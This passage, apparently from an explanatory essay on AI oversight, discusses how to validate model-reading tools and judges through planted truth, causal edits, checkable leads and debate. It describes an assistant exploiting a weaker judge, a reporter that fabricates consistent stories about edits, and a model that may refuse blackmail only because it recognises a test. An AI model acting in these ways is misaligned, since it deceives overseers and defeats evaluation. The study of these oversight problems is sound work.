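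Transluce illustrates the plan with an invented example in which the assistant practises against one judge, and a stronger judge from another company then scores its final answer. This should catch tricks that work only on the first judge, but it won't help where both judges make the same mistakes.

### Where the regress can stop

Each of these checks relies on another model as simulator, judge or detector, and someone can ask why that model deserves trust. To keep the question from recurring with each added model, an overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on another reader of the same kind.

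Planted truth provides such evidence because the researchers know the answer. They can therefore measure a reader's sensitivity and specificity, which they can't do from agreement between readers alone. But those figures may not hold for properties that nobody planted. The center raised this problem with proposals to train reporters in simulated worlds where people know the truth. A reporter might translate honestly in the simulation and still fail in the real world, and building a wide enough range of realistic simulations would be very hard. AI could generate them, but people would then need a way to find out what information the simulators hold.

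Causal tests end the chain of readers with a check on the model's behaviour. As with the edited NLA descriptions, a successful test doesn't confirm that the original description was accurate. The prize results include a more extreme counterexample, in which a reporter checks one part of the predictor's state for edits. If it finds one, it treats the edit as an instruction and generates a consistent, made-up story to match. This reporter would pass every test that relies on its own answers, so researchers should judge causal tests by the model's behaviour rather than the reader's account of the edit.

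If people can check a reader's lead themselves, they don't need to trust the reader. Once engineers have found the badly translated training examples, it no longer matters how the NLA works. But leads take time to check. At an hour per flag, checking all 1,080 flags from the single reader would take 1,080 hours and find 90 bad transcripts. Checking only the 180 flags that two independent readers agree on would take 180 hours and find 81. A lack of leads is not evidence that a model is safe, and some claims, such as one about a model's intentions, may not lead to anything that people can check.

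Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. It may take millions of attempts to find a prompt that makes a model encourage self-harm, but anyone can recognise the result. An overseer can use a very unreliable reader for such a search, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it. This approach fails when people can't recognise the misbehaviour, and human auditors have already missed about half of the planted flaws in records of AI safety research. Greenblatt suggests that debate between AI systems could help people understand more complicated cases. If even a well-run debate can't explain the harm, he expects a misaligned AI could act badly without leaving evidence that would convince people.

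The blackmail test is difficult for all of these approaches. Researchers could measure how often an NLA is right about suspicions they have planted in other models, but Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion may take a different form. They could edit the model's activations to reduce the suspicion and see whether it still refuses, but the edit might affect the refusal in some other way. The NLA's description would give researchers something to check only if it named the detail that made the scenario seem artificial, which they could then remove.

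They could also search for a more realistic version of the scenario in which the model does commit blackmail. If they found one, anyone could see the problem by reading the transcript, and the developer would no longer need the NLA to show it. If they didn't, they still couldn't tell whether the model would refuse in real life or had recognised every version as a test.
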